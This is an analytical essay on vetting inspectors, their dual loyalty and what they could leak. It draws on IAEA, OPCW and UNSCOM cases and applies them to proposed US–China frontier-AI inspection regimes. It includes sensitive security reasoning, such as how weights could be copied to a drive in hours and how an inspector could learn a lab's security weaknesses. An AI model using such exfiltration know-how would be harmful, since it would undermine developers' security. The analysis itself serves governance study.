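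A state can refuse an inspector without giving a reason, and a single refusal carries no penalty. The organization then has to find and train a replacement, who may need years to learn how a particular plant works. The inspector loses assignments without the kind of hearing that the Loyalty Board gave Americans. The threat of refusal also puts pressure on inspectors, because one who asks awkward questions may be unable to work in the countries that matter most.

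States also object to whole nationalities. The Security Council had given Iraq no say over who served on UNSCOM, the commission disarming it, but in autumn 1997 Iraq ordered the commission's American inspectors to leave. UNSCOM withdrew almost all of its staff rather than continue without them, and the Americans returned with their colleagues about a week later. Iraq's suspicion of the Americans had some basis, given what emerged in 1999 about American intelligence and UNSCOM. But Iraq was also hiding things from inspectors, which gave it reason to exclude honest inspectors as well as spies.

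### Iran's withdrawal of inspectors

On 16 September 2023 the IAEA announced that Iran had withdrawn its acceptance of several inspectors. Together with an earlier withdrawal, this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, including experts on uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or material for bombs. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, called the step disproportionate and unprecedented.

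Iran's foreign ministry accused the United States, Britain, France and Germany of misusing the IAEA's board for political purposes, days after they had led a call for Iran to cooperate with the agency. Iran did not claim to have caught any of the rejected inspectors spying. It was therefore using a right meant to protect it from untrustworthy individuals to respond to the actions of governments. This was probably within the letter of its agreement, which lets a state object at any time. Iran pointed out that it still accepted more than a hundred other inspectors, but that number gives little indication of how many of them understood centrifuges.

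Iran had barred inspectors before. In early 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions, it barred 38. In 2010 it barred two more, accusing them of false reporting, and the IAEA replied that it had full confidence in them. The agency complained that year that repeated objections to inspectors who knew Iran's facilities were hampering its work. Under the model agreement, such complaints go to the Board of Governors, which can press a state or report it to the Security Council but can't make it accept an inspector.

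In November 2024 Iran agreed to consider accepting four more experienced inspectors. The dispute was still unresolved when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency pulled its remaining inspectors out in early July. Some began returning in late August. By the end of 2025 they had visited undamaged sites but not the damaged enrichment plants.

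Iran's withdrawals in 2023 were much less drastic than shutting inspectors out, but they show how a state can weaken inspections while still admitting inspectors. They are also hard to answer, because the IAEA could hardly prove that Iran meant to remove expertise. A state trying to exclude suspected spies would probably also choose the nationals of rival powers who knew its secrets best.

### Options for an AI inspectorate

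An AI inspectorate would be more vulnerable to refusals than the IAEA. Only a few countries have frontier AI companies, so an inspector rejected by either the United States or China might lose half of their possible work. Many people who understand frontier model training have worked for one of these companies, which would give a government a plausible objection to almost any of them.

Published proposals, including the one by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, do not settle how to vet such inspectors. The three options here extrapolate from weapons inspection and the UN's experience, and the judgements about them are analysis, not findings from AI inspections.

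Under joint vetting, rival states would each investigate every candidate, and a candidate would need the approval of both. China would look hard for an American inspector's ties to US intelligence, and the United States would do the same for Chinese inspectors. No other arrangement includes an investigator who is motivated to find an inspector's ties to their own government. But each state would have to act on intelligence that it could not show the other. Each would also receive personal details about everyone who might enter its rival's laboratories, which it could use to recruit or blackmail them. Either state could also use its right to reject candidates to obstruct inspections, as Iran did.

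A cap on unexplained refusals would limit that abuse. If each of two states could strike 10 names from a list of 100 without giving reasons, the inspectorate would keep at least 80, and a panel could hear any further objections. But a cap on the whole list would not have helped the IAEA much in 2023, because Iran removed a few people with rare knowledge. The cap would have to apply within each speciality. For example, each state might get one unexplained refusal among ten experts on model training.

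A vetting unit inside the inspectorate would not depend on any government's opinion. The ICC's screening office is a working precedent, though a modest one. The unit could require candidates to sign releases for their bank, tax and police records as a condition of employment, and repeat the financial checks every year. It would be reasonably good at finding debts and unexplained income, but poor at finding ties to an intelligence service, because the service would not release its files.

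A neutral state could issue clearances instead, most naturally the country that hosts the inspectorate. The host would have police powers and an intelligence service, and the Dutch exposure of Cherkasov shows that a host can catch someone the organization has already accepted. But it would know little about the past of a candidate who had never lived there, unless it asked the home state. A country's neutrality can also mislead other governments. For decades, many governments bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland that the American and West German intelligence services secretly owned. China would probably be wary of a Swiss clearance for that reason.

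The most promising design probably combines parts of all three. The inspectorate would make the decision. Home states would supply facts, such as convictions and past employment, but no opinion about loyalty. The host state would check for false identities and links to intelligence services, and inspected states would have a limited number of refusals. Hinton's lost year also suggests that an inspectorate should set a deadline for every government's answer and hire without it if the deadline passes. American clearances were advisory on paper but worked as a veto because organizations waited for them.

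## Dual loyalty and the return to national service

Dual loyalty is a conflict between an inspector's duty to the organization and ties or obligations to their home state. Vetting can keep out some people with something to hide, but every inspector who passes it still has a home state. Ties to that state are not against the rules. The IAEA's *Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975) let staff keep their national sentiments and political convictions, provided they show "reserve and tact". The conflict arises when the home state could use information that the inspector has promised to keep from it.

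### Four forms of dual loyalty

In the mildest form, an inspector passes on information out of sympathy, without any order or reward, because the government at home seems to need it. Roger Richter, an American who worked in the IAEA's Middle East section, is probably an example. In 1980 he sent the US mission to the IAEA a report warning that Iraq planned to build a nuclear weapon. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, the State Department admitted that it had received the report, according to the JTA news agency's *Likelihood Emerges State Dept. May Never Report on Review of U.S. Arms*.

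Richter then resigned to testify before a Senate committee, although he had recently accepted a five-year contract extension (reported on the eve of his appearance in JTA's *Cranston Presents IAEA Documents Showing Iraq Could Have Produced Up to Three*). In his published testimony, *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, he argued that advance notice and limits on inspectors' authority gave Iraq many chances to divert nuclear material. The hearing record, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), includes the comments on his testimony that the IAEA sent the senators.

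Richter was right that Iraq wanted a bomb, and many people would call him a whistleblower. He also gave up a secure job, so career pressure doesn't explain what he did. But while he still worked for the IAEA, he reported on one member state to the government of another. He said that only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors had visited Iraq since 1976, which suggests that he relied on what he had learned in the office. If his report contained unpublished information from his job, sending it without permission broke the agency's rules, however good his reasons were.

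Career dependence can influence even an inspector who has no wish to help the home government. The home ministry controls the inspector's next job, and as Yakimetz discovered, a government can damage an international career without making any threat. Such an inspector may answer questions that a more secure colleague would refuse.

Such questions arise most often in the debriefing. A ministry that has spared an expert for three years will want to know what the expert learned. Most of this is harmless, such as how the organization sets its budget or how a national laboratory should prepare for an inspection. But someone may then ask how another country's plant handles a particular step, and the returning official may sketch the layout to explain. Both people may hold security clearances and feel that they are talking among colleagues, so this can happen without either of them thinking of it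 as a leak.

Legal compulsion means that the home state's law requires the inspector to help it. The state can demand a specific answer and punish a refusal, and it may forbid the inspector from telling the organization about the demand.

In recruited espionage, an intelligence service directs the inspector and often pays for the information. This can produce much better information than a sympathizer provides, because the service knows which questions its own engineers can't answer and can tell the inspector what to look for, while a sympathizer passes on only what seems important. But espionage also creates evidence that investigators may find, such as payments, meetings and equipment, whereas a debriefing in a ministry office leaves almost none.

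### A law that compels assistance

The best-known national law of this kind is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law", in a common English translation, and to protect any secrets of intelligence work they learn. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask citizens for this help.

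If Chinese law is read broadly, a Chinese inspector who received such a request would break the law by refusing it, and perhaps also by reporting it to the organization. Complying would violate the inspector's duty of independence.

Lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches, and most of the argument has concerned the telecommunications company Huawei. American officials have treated Article 7 as a duty to spy on request. Lawyers supporting Huawei told US regulators in 2018 that Chinese law did not authorize the government to make the company plant backdoors in its equipment. Supporters of a narrow reading also point to the words "in accordance with law" and to Article 8, which requires the agencies to respect people's rights. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the wording matters little if nobody can enforce those limits against the Chinese state.

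Whether the law applies abroad is also disputed, but an inspector would have a weaker case than a company. A foreign subsidiary can argue that it is not a Chinese organization, but a Chinese inspector in Vienna is still a Chinese citizen, and Article 7 makes no exception for citizens who live abroad. China has promised in the UN Charter and later treaties not to influence international civil servants, so one could argue that a request to an inspector would not be "in accordance with law". That argument is reasonable, but relying on it would be risky for an inspector with parents in Shanghai.

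The law makes it harder for an honest inspector to refuse a request from the intelligence services, but it doesn't make Chinese inspectors a unique risk. Soviet officials at the UN worked for their intelligence services decades earlier, and a government without such a law can still appeal to patriotism or hint at a promotion.

### A leak by design

One can object to secondment without assuming that anyone is a spy. A seconded inspector will go back to working for the home state, and if that state competes with the inspected state, it will want to know what the inspector saw. Guards at a laboratory can search bags and telephones, but they can't remove what an inspector remembers. Secondment itself therefore passes knowledge to governments, even if nobody intended this when writing the rules.

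Small risks also add up. If 20 inspectors go home each year and each has an independent 5% chance of passing on something important, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 64%. The 5% is invented, but the organization would struggle to show that the true figure is lower.

Secrecy rules can do little to stop returning inspectors from using some of what they learned, because they can use it without telling anyone. An engineer who has seen a foreign plant solve a difficult problem cannot forget that the solution works, and may steer a project at home towards it without ever mentioning where the idea came from.

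The argument is weaker for information that is hard to remember. An inspector can probably recall the layout of a plant or the principle behind a process, but not several hundred temperatures and pressures. Many home states also have no use for what their inspectors see, although they could still trade it to an ally that could use it.

Defenders of secondment can reply that inspectors swear an oath to serve only the organization, and that after several years many come to think of themselves as inspectors first. This should make them reluctant to betray a confidence, but it offers less protection against an engineer unknowingly reusing an idea learned during an inspection.

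A second defence relies on reputation. Arms inspection is a small profession, and an inspector known for leaking would struggle to find international work again. But this deters only inspectors who expect to be caught and want another international job. An official who plans to spend the next twenty years in their home ministry may gain more by passing it information.

Governments also have an interest in preserving inspections. A state that exploits its inspectors risks a scandal, after which other countries may restrict access or reject the findings. This incentive is weaker than it looks, because the state that receives the secret gets the whole benefit immediately, while all members share the damage, and only if the leak comes out. The United States had as strong an interest as anyone in disarming Iraq, yet American intelligence used UNSCOM to collect information for itself.

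### Seconded officials at the European Commission

The most useful research on whether seconded officials stay loyal to their governments concerns the European Commission, the EU's executive body, where Trondal, Murdoch and Geys studied "seconded national experts". These are mostly national civil servants who work there for up to six years. Their home employers keep paying their salaries, and most people assume they will return. The researchers chose them because they seemed the least likely of the Commission's staff to be independent.

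Between January and April 2011, the researchers sent a web survey to all 1,098 experts then working at the Commission, and 400 (about 36%) took part. In one pair of questions, the experts rated how far they felt they acted as representatives of the Commission and of their own government in their daily work. In another, they rated how much weight they gave to the best interests of the Commission and of their home country when making a proposal. The researchers subtracted each person's home-country score from their Commission score, so zero meant equal attachment and a positive number meant that the Commission came first.

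The experts leaned towards the Commission on both measures. The researchers found only weak support for a "revolving door" theory, which predicts that people who expect to go home will try to please their future employer. How the Commission treated the experts mattered more. Those who felt they were treated the same as permanent staff behaved more like permanent staff. Experts from federal states reported weaker attachment to both their country and the Commission, perhaps because some felt loyal to a region instead, but the data were not sufficient to confirm this.

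This is evidence against the view that secondees simply serve whoever pays them. The finding about equal treatment is also practical, since an inspectorate could give seconded inspectors the same offices, training and responsibilities as everyone else at little cost. But the causation might run the other way, because people who already identify with the Commission may be more likely to feel fairly treated by it.

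The result is not a reliable guide to the loyalty of inspectors. The experts were describing their own loyalty and were expected to put the Commission first, so anyone secretly working for a government would have given the same answer. Nearly two thirds of the experts did not take part, and those who felt out of place at the Commission may have been less willing to answer the survey. An average can also hide a few disloyal people, and one disloyal inspector may be enough to expose a secret.

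The setting was also friendly. EU members compete over policy, but they share a market and a court, and most are military allies. A French official who favours the Commission over Paris gives up very little. An American inspecting a Chinese laboratory, or a Chinese inspector in an American one, could have to choose between the inspecting body and a home government that believes its security is at stake. The survey also asked about representation and proposals, and an official can put the Commission's interests first in a proposal and still tell a ministry what is in the files.

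The experts answered while still in Brussels. If good treatment by the Commission makes people loyal to it, loyalty depends partly on where someone works. The same process could make an inspector loyal to the national government again within a few months of going home.

### Munir Ahmad Khan

The most prominent person to move from the IAEA to a nuclear weapons programme is Munir Ahmad Khan, a Pakistani engineer. He joined the agency in 1958 and headed its reactor engineering division, according to Prospect's *The great Khan of Pakistan's nukes*. In January 1972 he flew from Vienna to a meeting in Multan between Pakistan's scientists and its president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who wanted a bomb, according to Dawn. Khan chaired the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission from that year until 1991. He also chaired the IAEA's Board of Governors in 1986 and 1987, according to *Munir Ahmad Khan 1927-1999*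 (1999), an obituary by ICTP, a physics centre in Trieste.

Accounts differ on how much of the bomb was his work. Prospect credits his side with almost everything from uranium mining onwards. The Nuclear Museum writes that he had little control over the weapons programme after A. Q. Khan began enriching uranium in 1976.

Either way, his career is poor evidence that inspectors leak, because he worked on reactors and was not an inspector. Before he joined the IAEA, he had earned a master's degree in nuclear engineering in the United States and trained there under a programme for countries that wanted civilian reactors. Pakistan had many other people with similar training. By 1961 it had placed 70 scientists and engineers in American atomic laboratories and about as many in others like Britain's Harwell, according to Physics Today's *Pakistan's nuclear Taj Mahal*. The IAEA presumably improved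 his management skills and widened his contacts, but an organization that tried to stop staff from taking such general experience home could hardly recruit anyone.

In a 1999 speech, Khan recalled an episode that comes closer to the problem. He said he had visited India's nuclear complex at Trombay in 1964, while working for the IAEA, and had described it to Bhutto the following year. The two men then tried and failed to persuade Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, to build a bomb. Munir Khan went to Trombay as a visitor, and his hosts may have shown him nothing they considered secret. But he was an international civil servant who told his home state about a rival's nuclear plant, apparently because he thought his country needed to know. An inspector who did the same after seeing confidential areas would clearly be leaking out of sympathy.

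### The Iraqi inspector

The other case concerns Iraq and is harder to verify. Khidhir Hamza, who worked in Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before defecting to the West, has claimed that an Iraqi who served as an IAEA inspector brought back knowledge that helped the country evade safeguards. Hamza gave a first-hand account of the programme in *An Insider's Story* (1998).

Testimony in Iran Watch's *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency* provides some independent support for part of this. According to the testimony, the Iraqi official who eventually told the IAEA about one of Iraq's violations was "himself a former Agency inspector". Iraq therefore had at least one former inspector in a position to know about its secret work, but the testimony doesn't establish that his experience made the work easier to hide.

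Hamza also had a stake in the argument over inspections. Shortly before the 2003 war, he dismissed those then under way in Iraq in *Inspections Are a Total Waste of Time*. After the invasion, American investigators found no active nuclear weapons programme. The same article says that Iraq's "sources in the IAEA" advised in 1974 that a French research reactor should cost no more than $50 million. Iraq ended up paying more than $200 million, so even if the story is true, the advice did little to lower the price.

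His claim about the inspector is plausible, but the effect may have been modest. Iraq did much of its weapons work at undeclared sites, and before 1991 the IAEA in practice inspected only declared ones. Anyone could work out that limit from published agreements. A former inspector could add details such as which records inspectors compare, where they usually put cameras, and what they tend to overlook when short of time.

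An inspector who returns to national service after a few years abroad brings back knowledge of the inspectorate's own methods, which the government can use to deceive later inspectors. That government is itself one the inspectorate is supposed to check. Rules that focus on protecting inspected states can easily miss this risk, because the knowledge is neither general expertise nor another country's industrial secret.

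Neither man's case documents an inspector passing a foreign plant's secrets to his own government. That is mildly reassuring, but a successful debriefing would rarely become public.

### Secrecy after the job ends

Both the IAEA and the OPCW forbid former inspectors to reveal what they learned. Under the IAEA regulations of 1975, staff may not pass unpublished information from their work to "any person or government" without permission, unless their duties require it. The obligation continues indefinitely after they leave. A former inspector who tells a ministry colleague about a foreign reactor has therefore broken it, even if the colleague has a security clearance.

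The OPCW's documents seem to differ on how long former staff must keep secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* bars staff from communicating confidential information to any state and requires each of them to sign a secrecy agreement covering their employment and the five years after it. Read alone, this seems to free an inspector to describe a chemical process in the sixth year after leaving, when the information may still be valuable. But the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes the agreements as remaining in effect after staff leave, mentions no limit, and adds that the code of conduct also still applies. The five years are probably best understood as a minimum. A new inspectorate's treaty should state that any such period is a minimum, to avoid disputes.

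Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017), any unauthorized disclosure to a person, company or government is a breach, regardless of intention or consequences.

The best-documented attempt to enforce these duties against former inspectors arose from the OPCW's investigation of a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in April 2018, and did not involve a home state. An employee, Ian Henderson, wrote an unauthorized assessment suggesting that two gas cylinders at the scene had been placed there by hand rather than having fallen from the air. The assessment appeared on a website in May 2019, after the OPCW's official report had found reasonable grounds to believe that the attackers had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine.

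Investigators interviewed 29 people and found that Henderson had given university professors a USB drive containing material in the OPCW's most sensitive category. They also found that Brendan Whelan, who had left in August 2018, kept discussing similar material with staff, some of whom had no need to know it. Both men refused to cooperate. The OPCW could not establish who had sent the assessment to the website.

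The organization censured them, and Whelan (2026) writes that it also barred him from working there for life. According to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026), he appealed to the ILO's employment tribunal, which ruled that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had first sought. Whelan writes that the tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse the sanction. Al-Bab, which is highly critical of him, says the case was about procedure and did not decide what happened in Douma.

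The affair took about six years, even though it was in some ways an easy case. The leaked document was public, and the OPCW had witnesses and a drive it could examine, but it could not make former employees answer questions. A private debriefing in a foreign ministry would leave investigators far less evidence.

### Who could punish a former inspector

After an inspector leaves, the OPCW's Director-General can impose three penalties: a written censure, a ban on future employment there, and the loss of financial benefits such as those from its provident fund. An official with a secure government job may not care about a censure or a ban. Losing the benefits would hurt more, but a grateful home state could reimburse the official.

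Inspectors have legal immunity for their official acts, so the Director-General must waive it before they can face criminal prosecution for those acts, and may do so even after they leave. The OPCW policy reserves waivers for serious breaches in which an individual was responsible and damage resulted. A state must then prosecute. In the 1990s, the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW discussed which states might have jurisdiction, and whether several could have it at once. The present policy largely leaves states to settle jurisdiction in each case, and requires them to act only "to the extent possible".

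If the inspector has gone home, the state best able to prosecute is the one that received the secret. It would have to try its own official for giving it information it wanted. The inspected state could also bring charges, but many countries don't extradite their citizens, so it might have to wait for the former inspector to travel abroad.

The inspected state can also pursue the home state through the OPCW. The policy provides for a commission of 20 people, chosen from government nominees, to handle confidentiality disputes. The commission tries mediation first and can then write a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only if both states agree to ask for one. The organization may also be reluctant to press the matter. Tavadian points out that an organization that relies on a country's seconded staff may be unable to refuse them. Such an organization would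 presumably also hesitate to accuse that country of stealing secrets.

The IAEA has a similar weakness. Its Director General can waive immunity, but the agency has no criminal court and depends on states to prosecute.

The OPCW already has a stricter rule for observers at challenge inspections. A state that requests a challenge inspection of another state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees. The requesting state is fully responsible for that observer and must ensure that there are effective penalties for leaks, comparable to those its own officials would face.

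A new inspectorate could apply the same rule to its inspectors. Each home state would have to make it a crime for them to reveal an inspected state's secrets, even to their own government. Few governments would prosecute an official they had just debriefed. But a returning inspector who did not want to talk could tell the ministry that answering would be illegal, which may make the law more useful as a reason to refuse than as a threat of prosecution.

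## What an inspector of frontier AI could learn and carry home

What an AI inspector could tell their home state depends on how much an agreement lets them see. No government has had to decide how much access to allow, because as of December 2026 inspection of frontier AI exists only in talks and proposals.

### Talks and proposals

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI safety. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two reached no formal AI agreement when they met again in Washington in September, though US officials had just announced plans for an incident line. The two governments also proposed to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) describe mistrust and accusations of AI theft as obstacles in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system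 for AI safety*.

Even talks can give away information. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think the dialogue serves US security because it offers insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese delegates presumably hope to learn something too. A government that values what its diplomats learn in talks would value what an inspector could learn on a visit much more.

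Trump rejects global regulation of AI, but other governments want more oversight. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026).

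One of the more detailed proposals is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100 AI chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips and would check that permitted training used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

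### Transparency against security

Any inspection agreement has to balance access against secrecy. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, takes this trade-off from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who used it to explain why arms control is so rare.

Suppose one could measure access on a scale from 0 to 10. If a rival needs at least 6 to be confident that nobody is cheating, and the inspected state can tolerate at most 4, they cannot reach an agreement. If better inspection methods reduce what the rival needs to 3, an agreement becomes possible, even if the two governments trust each other no more than before.

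Harack and colleagues think the severity of the trade-off depends mainly on how sensitive the information is, how much an inspection reveals beyond what the agreement requires, and how much the other side could find out without inspecting. If the other side's intelligence services already know everything an inspector might notice, the inspected state loses no secrets by allowing the inspection.

### Inspecting the hardware

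A data centre contains racks of specialized chips, the cables that connect them, and equipment for power and cooling. In the simplest proposals, inspectors would count the chips, examine them for tampering and set up cameras, mainly to check that declared chips stay in place. Such visits could begin almost immediately with current technology, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier verification research.

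Harack and colleagues argue that an inspector who walks through a data centre using only their own senses is exceedingly unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive. The inspector would see the building's layout, the hardware and the connections, which are what they came to examine. They could stand a metre from a server storing a secret model's weights and learn nothing about the weights, because the server looks the same whatever files are on it.

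This is convincing for secrets about AI models, but less convincing for secrets about the site. A rival could learn from the number of chips how much computing power the inspected state has, although the parties to an agreement would presumably have decided to share that. The chips' location could help someone plan an attack. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to object to revealing where their own chips are, and advise states to keep military equipment away from AI data centres so that inspectors don't see it.

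MIRI would also have inspectors audit a site's security, so they would learn which doors, cameras or procedures were weak. Such weaknesses are easy to remember, and an intelligence service could use them later to steal something the inspector never saw. Knowledge of them may be the most valuable thing a disloyal hardware inspector could take home.

Nobody can memorize a frontier model's weights, but an inspector with a device and a minute alone at the right machine might be able to start stealing them. Scher and colleagues put the size of modern models at hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Reading out a trillion weights at one per second would take almost 32,000 years. At one byte per weight, however, they take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection carrying 100 megabytes per second could copy them in less than three hours. Guards should therefore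 search inspectors on the way in as well as on the way out.

Inspectors could not examine every chip often. Nvidia alone shipped about 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023, according to an estimate that Harack and colleagues cite. Inspectors would physically inspect a site to confirm its hardware at the start, to recheck parts of it after maintenance or a challenge, and perhaps to make random checks that require someone on site.

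### Why a missile is easier to inspect than code

Weapons inspectors have long worked under rules that limit what they see. Harack and colleagues mention restricting access, covering an object with a shroud, and weighing it or measuring its outside instead of looking at it directly. An escort can also keep the team to an agreed route. These methods work because a missile treaty may limit only the number and type of missiles. An inspector can confirm that a covered object has the right length and weight without learning how its guidance system works.

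Even the rules for counting missiles took careful drafting. The INF Treaty covered some missiles that closely resembled others it did not cover, and the verification protocol for the 1991 START treaty ran to about 500 pages. But the negotiators succeeded, and counting chips resembles counting missiles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of the lessons for AI, concludes that with enough preparation the foreseeable challenges would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. That conclusion depends partly on having a secure and affordable way to verify hardware without exposing private information.

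Covers like those used to hide details in missile inspections are much less useful when an agreement restricts how companies develop AI. If a treaty bans a training method, a person or a machine has to examine the method, which may be the company's most valuable secret. Biological weapons are a closer comparison than missiles. Offensive and defensive biological work are hard to tell apart, so effective inspectors would have to gather information about the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets. Harack and colleagues give this as a main reason why the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol.

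### Assessors who read code and data

Harack and colleagues use the word "assessor" for a person who judges compliance from information such as code, training data and models. They prefer software to do most of this work, with people filling in while the software is immature and serving as a last resort when it detects a problem or one side disputes a result. As a partial precedent, Microsoft and Huawei have let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms.

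Nobody can verifiably wipe a human assessor's memory after an evaluation, as operators can with a computer's. The report therefore suggests a strict procedure for assessors. The two sides would set up a data centre on neutral territory and both monitor its hardware, staff and physical security. For the most sensitive work, it would have no connection to outside networks. The inspected state would have to approve each piece of material an assessor saw, and might offer only summary measurements. For each judgement, the assessor could send out a single bit, meaning yes or no, perhaps using a flag visible from far outside the building.

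An assessor who can send out only one bit per compliance judgement can smuggle out very little information. A thousand judgements would produce 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of ordinary text, and the assessor would have to give false answers about compliance to use them as a code. But this limit applies only while the assessor is inside the building. A disloyal assessor could go home and describe what they had read.

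The material on which human judgement helps most is also the easiest for an inspector to leak. An inspector who looked at a finished model for a week could not reproduce it, and Harack and colleagues doubt that people can add much to what their tools detect in something that large. People can understand and remember smaller things, such as a plan for how a company will run a model. An inspector might need only a paragraph to explain which mixture of training data worked best, or that an expensive idea had failed and was not worth trying.

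The paper proposes restricting assessors after their posting. A moderate version would ban them from working for any state or major AI company for several years. An extreme version, which the paper describes as unworkable in most cases, would have them live and work in isolated places for years. The paper also suggests that assessors could see the most sensitive material early in their posting and do less sensitive work later, so that they would spend part of the waiting period doing useful work.

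Even the moderate ban would rule out ordinary secondment. It would also shrink the pool of candidates, because most people who understand frontier models would expect to work for an AI company again. An inspectorate would have to pay assessors enough to make up for years outside their profession.

### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, want inspectors to see almost everything. Under their "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier AI companies. They could question employees, visit data centres and read the companies' messages, work logs, code repositories and records of chip use. Their access would be "read-only", so they could not operate the systems.

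Such inspections would need no new technology, according to the paper, because most AI companies already record experiments and even employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI agents to search the records for possible violations, then investigate the suspicious ones themselves. They could check whether any of the jobs that used the most computing power involved AI systems doing AI research on their own, and what skills a company was training into a model. Counting chips can't establish this. A large project would also be hard to hide from inspectors who can read the messages of the people working on it.

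A disloyal inspector would gain a great deal from access to a company's messages and logs. The messages contain the reasons for decisions as well as the results, and the logs show which experiments failed. If engineers at home were stuck on a problem, the inspector could search for how the foreign company had solved it, then ask one of its employees to explain. An AI agent that can find violations in the records could also find trade secrets. The inspector would also learn who the best researchers were and perhaps who was unhappy, which would help an intelligence service recruit them.

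Read-only access stops inspectors from changing files but not from copying what they read, unless the company also controls their computers and what they carry. The proposal doesn't list model weights among the things inspectors would read, and there seems to be little reason to give them access. But repositories and messages could show inspectors where a company stores its weights and who can access them.

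An inspector who reports home might not count as disloyal. Choussat and Khoja describe inspectors from two rival governments who, like the Americans at Votkinsk, could openly report to their own governments unless the agreement forbade it. A promise of secrecy would matter more if an international organization sent the inspectors, but the inspected company would have to rely on that promise to protect nearly everything it knows.

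The table compares the three levels of access. The gains are inferences from the proposals, since nobody has carried out any of these inspections.

| Access | Could the inspector take weights? | Could the inspector take algorithmic secrets? | What else the home state might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware in data centres | Only with a device or an accomplice | Very few | Numbers and locations of chips, weak points in security |
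| Selected code, data and models in a controlled facility | Not if the facility's security works | Whatever the inspector reads and remembers | Little beyond the selected material |
| A whole company | Not through the proposed access alone, but it could help a later theft | Most of them | Plans, failed experiments, names of possible recruits |

### Can states steal the secrets anyway?

Choussat and Khoja say whole-lab inspection would change the risk of leaks little, because states can already steal AI companies' secrets. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs in internal chat channels. A state can bribe or coerce employees, break into company networks, or hide spyware in hardware before delivery. Choussat and Khoja conclude that any country racing ahead would quickly lose its secrets to its rival.

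In terms of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, the argument is that spying has already removed most of what secrecy protects. It is legitimate, and other researchers share part of its premise. MIRI warns that existing AI chips may not be secure against well-resourced states. Harack and colleagues write that a neutral data centre would face security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

But Choussat and Khoja give no evidence of how much states have stolen, only reasons why theft should be possible. Some of these reasons are weaker than others. An engineer who moves from one Californian company to another spreads secrets within the United States, which doesn't necessarily help China. Published research reveals little about the methods that companies keep secret.

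If rivals routinely obtained everything, the leading countries would probably also be about level. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. That lead is short, but it suggests that some advantages don't leak at once. The evidence is imperfect because a chip shortage could also hold back a company that had stolen every idea.

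How much an inspector adds to what a rival can already steal depends heavily on the company's security. Suppose an inspector can see 80% of a company's important secrets, and theft gives the rival a share of them regardless of what the inspector sees. If theft already yields 90%, the inspector raises the total to 98%. If theft yields 30%, the inspector raises it to 86%. These percentages are invented, but they show that the argument that inspectors add little works only if security is very poor. The argument also weakens whenever companies improve their security while inspectors' access stays the same.

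An inspector also has advantages over a spy. A spy costs money, takes years to place and may go to prison. Stolen files may be incomplete or lack the one message that explains them, and a company that discovers a break-in can fix the weakness and change its plans. An inspector has steady access, can ask follow-up questions and does nothing suspicious by reading. Only a few governments are good enough at espionage to steal from a well-defended AI company, but an international inspectorate with staff from many countries would give more governments a chance to learn such a company's secrets.

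A slowdown would reduce the immediate value of some stolen secrets, because neither side could make full use of a better training method while large training jobs were prohibited. But both would still know the method, and if the agreement collapsed, the side that had learned more from inspections would be in a stronger position. A state that expects a collapse therefore has reason to collect as much as it can beforehand.

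Choussat and Khoja show that inspectors would do less damage than a list of everything they see would suggest, but not that the damage would be small. Their case for whole-lab inspection is stronger if it rests on the danger of uncontrolled AI development. Governments that feared a catastrophe might knowingly give up their companies' secrets to prevent one, but the loss would be great and the companies would probably resist.

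### Letting machines look instead

The alternative is to reduce what any person sees. Lawfare describes the basic idea as privacy-preserving computation. A company runs an agreed program on its private data. The other side can confirm that the right program ran on the right data, but it sees only the result.

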